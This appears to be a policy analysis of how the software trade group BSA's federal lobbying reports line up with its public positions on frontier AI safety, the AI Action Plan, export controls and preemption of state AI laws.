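BSA was much more specific about frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. It wants any safety law to cover only models that exceed a high threshold for computing power and show dangerous capabilities in an evaluation. Those capabilities are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and advanced cyberattacks. If Congress requires incident reports, BSA wants them limited to events such as the theft of a model's weights, and sent to a single national body.

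BSA's filings have become less specific about AI risk and safety. In 2024 BSA named S. 3312, which included risk assessments, and the Federal AI Risk Management Act. It named no replacement for either in later reports. None of the AI bills in the April 2026 *Lobbying Report* would set safety rules for frontier models, so any lobbying on such rules would have to fall under the entry for AI "generally". BSA also lists among its policy filings a February 2026 multi-industry letter about preserving NIST's AI risk-management framework. The letter went to the Commerce Department, which BSA reported contacting that quarter, but BSA didn't name the framework in its report, so the general entry would have to cover the letter too.

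Two of the July requests also have no matching bill in the April report. BSA wants developers of generative AI applications to put machine-readable markers in AI-made images, audio and video. It opposes visible labels, which it considers too easy to remove. BSA also supports a legal right against unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which BSA did list, covers only sexually exploitative images.

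Much of BSA's work on AI rules happens in the states, which the LDA doesn't cover, so it doesn't belong in the issue descriptions of a federal report. Between January 2025 and June 2026, BSA posted 18 letters or pieces of testimony on state bills, in Virginia, Maryland, California, Colorado and elsewhere. Some concerned other subjects, such as copyright. BSA also opposed California's AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions.

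### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration asked the public for ideas before it wrote the AI Action Plan. In *BSA Comments on an AI Action Plan* (2025), filed on 12 March, BSA made five requests:

- more secure and efficient use of AI by federal agencies
- more investment in research and infrastructure, including the National AI Research Resource
- digital trade policies and international standards that suit US companies
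- education and training for workers
- copyright rules that let developers train AI on protected works under the "fair use" exception

Mitchell (2025) reported in *BSA Urges White House to Advocate for Streamlined Standards, International Engagement* that BSA also wanted a single, flexible standard for AI governance.

BSA published its US agenda for AI adoption on 21 July 2025, two days before the administration released the plan. In August, BSA compared the two and found that they agreed on the main themes. The table below adds entries from BSA's April 2026 lobbying report.

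| Subject | BSA's agenda | The plan, as BSA summarised it | BSA's April 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Expand the National AI Research Resource | More research funding and public-private partnerships | Names the CREATE AI Act |
| Government purchasing | Simpler buying of commercial AI tools | Shared AI services, model contract language | Names software-purchasing bills |
| Cybersecurity | Risk-based policies, AI for cyber defence | Better security, sharing of threat information | Names bills, including one on information sharing |
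| Workforce | AI education, training, better labour data | Retraining money, AI literacy | General entry and one bill on employment |
| International policy | Fewer barriers to digital trade and data flows | Work with allies on standards, exports and governance | General entries on market access and trade agreements |
| Energy and computing infrastructure | Investment in energy and connectivity | Computing infrastructure and energy supply | No entry |
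| Government data | Data that is easier to use for AI | Agency data readiness and data-sharing | No entry |

BSA's comparison overstated the similarities in places. Under governance, BSA's agenda called for national privacy and cybersecurity frameworks and risk-based AI rules. BSA matched these with different measures in the plan, which supported coordination between agencies and US leadership on standards. BSA ended the post by repeating its call for federal AI and privacy laws.

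BSA also left copyright out of the comparison, although it had been one of the five requests in March. On the copyright page of its April 2026 report, BSA described its subject as copyright "protection and enforcement" in international markets. From that filing, a reader would reasonably conclude that BSA wants stronger copyright. That is true for software piracy, but on AI training BSA wants the law to stay flexible enough for developers to use other people's works.

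BSA did not name the plan in any of the five in-house reports, though it lobbied on most of the same subjects. The March comments need no explanation because they answered a published request. The plan was eight months old by the end of the quarter covered by the April 2026 report, and BSA may have been working on overlapping bills instead. If its lobbyists pressed the White House or Commerce on how to carry out the plan, "Artificial Intelligence generally" was a poor description of that work.

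### Exports

BSA has taken a clear public position on promoting American AI abroad but a rather vague one on restricting it. In its August 2025 post, BSA accepted that narrow export controls can serve national security but asked for "a more calibrated approach" that would not hurt US companies or slow AI adoption in other countries.

The promotion side concerns the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched on 21 October 2025 to help groups of companies sell packages of US AI technology abroad. According to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, the programme carries out a core recommendation of the AI Action Plan. BSA had already praised the idea in its submission on the AI Export Stack Initiative (2025), citing geopolitical benefits for the United States and its allies. Aaron Cooper, BSA's head of global policy,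 then called for a "flexible and modular approach" (Kelley, 2025, *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Commends White House Engagement on AI*). A modular programme would presumably be easier for a software-only company to join than one built around complete packages of chips, data centres and models.

BSA sent Commerce further comments on the programme in December, after commenting in October on a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of certain listed foreign entities. BSA did not name the programme or the rule in its April 2026 report, but the comments were exempt and came in an earlier quarter.

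BSA reported lobbying on three export bills, the GAIN AI Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, but no published BSA position on any of them could be found. The filings are the better source on these bills, since they at least show that BSA was interested in them.

The chip industry was much more open. SIA (2025), the trade association for US semiconductor companies, asked Congress to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. It objected to a presumption that the government would deny export licences to companies that couldn't make the required certification. SIA called the requirements impossible to meet in practice and predicted lasting damage to global demand for US chips.

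On 9 October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, according to Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2025) in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*. BSA wrote to congressional leaders about the bill a week later. Mitchell (2025), in *BSA CEO Victoria Espinel Highlights AI Priorities and Calls for Changes*, reported that BSA wanted changes to restrictions aimed at "countries of concern". That could refer to chip exports, but Congress uses the same phrase for limits on what the government buys, so it doesn't show BSA's view of the GAIN AI Act.

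BSA had a second chance to comment on chip legislation with the 2027 defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills were going into the Senate version. BSA's August letter on the defence bill covered 25 provisions but didn't mention the chip bills. BSA welcomed 19 of the provisions, asked for changes related to two on hardware supply chains, and opposed four, including a ban on share buybacks by defence contractors.

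BSA's members may disagree about the export bills. The bills would directly affect its cloud companies, but many other members sell neither chips nor computing power. BSA has asked for "calibrated" controls, which suggests that it would want the Remote Access Security Act narrowed, but this is a guess based on general language.

### Five attempts at preemption

Preemption has been the most contested of these subjects. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year pause on state AI laws, and the Senate's version made the pause a condition for receiving federal broadband money. On 30 June Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that would spare some state laws if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, replied that states arguably still couldn't enforce laws protecting artists' voices or children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove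 the pause. House leaders later considered adding preemption to the 2026 defence bill, but the final act did not include it.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and have two advisers draft a proposal for Congress. The White House released the resulting framework on 20 March 2026, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework as Congress Weighs Competing Legislative* (2026). Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined safety rules for frontier models with broad preemption.

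BSA was cautious at first about the proposed pause on state AI laws. Five days before the Senate vote, Craig Albright said in a BSA statement that the pause was meant to prevent a "worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws (BSA, 2025). He supported national standards but didn't ask senators to vote for the pause.

By January 2026 Albright had a more definite proposal. BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) argues that when Congress sets a national approach to a specific AI issue, it should override state laws on that issue only. States would keep their role in areas such as consumer protection, fraud and the workplace. Albright argued that a patchwork of rules imposes costs on businesses that adopt AI as well as on its developers, and that a narrow measure has a better chance of support from both parties.

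Albright's example was frontier safety. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to conduct safety assessments, publish documentation and report incidents, and New York was aligning its law with California's. Both deal with national security risks, such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which Albright said the federal government is often best placed to handle. Congress could require developers to write a safety framework and disclose information about it. It could also set voluntary disclosure standards and exempt companies that meet them from state transparency rules.

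BSA welcomed the White House framework in March and repeated the slogan. BSA (2026) praised the Great American AI Act draft and offered comments on its definitions, thresholds and audits, but did not mention preemption. In the letter to the Commerce Committee, dated 10 July and posted on 14 July, BSA asked for a national standard that covers the development and use of AI and preempts "corresponding" state rules.

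### What opponents say, and BSA's answer

Opponents of the 2025 pause mainly argued that it would have removed state protections without replacing them. A coalition including Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told senators that families rely on state laws. LawAI, a legal think tank, called the pause unprecedented, though it did not object to all deregulation by preemption. In 1978, for example, Congress overrode state rules on airline fares and routes after deciding that competition would serve passengers better, whereas the 2025 pause did not come with any federal AI policy.

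BSA's principle addresses that objection well because, if state law gives way only where Congress has legislated, a federal rule always replaces it.

It's less clear that the federal rule would be as good. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt so many state laws. BSA's suggestion has a similar weakness, because a company could escape a mandatory state disclosure rule by following a voluntary federal one.

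"Precision" would also protect fewer state laws as the federal law gets broader. If Congress regulated only frontier models, a state law on hiring software would survive because it deals with a different issue. It might not survive if Congress passed the broader standard in BSA's July letter, which covers AI development and use. Courts would have to decide what counts as the same issue. Just Security, a law and policy website, raised a similar concern that judges could interpret the White House's proposed tests in ways Congress didn't expect.

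### Why the filings don't mention it

BSA did not name preemption in any of its five in-house reports. The two that matter most cover April to June 2025, when the pause was before Congress, and January to March 2026, when BSA launched its proposal.

The lack of a bill to cite is a weak explanation for the omission of preemption. The budget bill had a number, H.R. 1, throughout the fight over the pause. In early 2026 the White House framework was not yet a bill and the Great American AI Act draft was still months away, but BSA can list a topic without a bill number. The same April 2026 report lists "content moderation and Section 230 generally", and BSA could have added "preemption of state AI laws".

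BSA's catch-all entry for the defence bill could cover only the late-2025 attempt, because the pause was in a different bill and the March framework was a separate proposal.

BSA's lukewarm statement on the pause makes it plausible that its lobbyists did not lobby on it. It is harder to believe that they avoided preemption in early 2026. In BSA's *National AI Legislative Framework Sets Path for Action by Congress* (20 March 2026), Victoria Espinel said that BSA "has urged lawmakers" to adopt its approach to preemption. She may have meant only Albright's article, which the LDA exempts. More likely, BSA's lobbyists had discussed preemption with Congress and BSA reported the work as "Artificial Intelligence generally". That would probably be lawful, but it is less specific than the official guidance calls for.

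BSA's report for July to September 2026, due on 20 October, is a better test of whether its filings match its public positions, because BSA sent its July letter directly to Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell and asked outright for preemption. If Albright's team followed up on that request, BSA should name preemption in the report.
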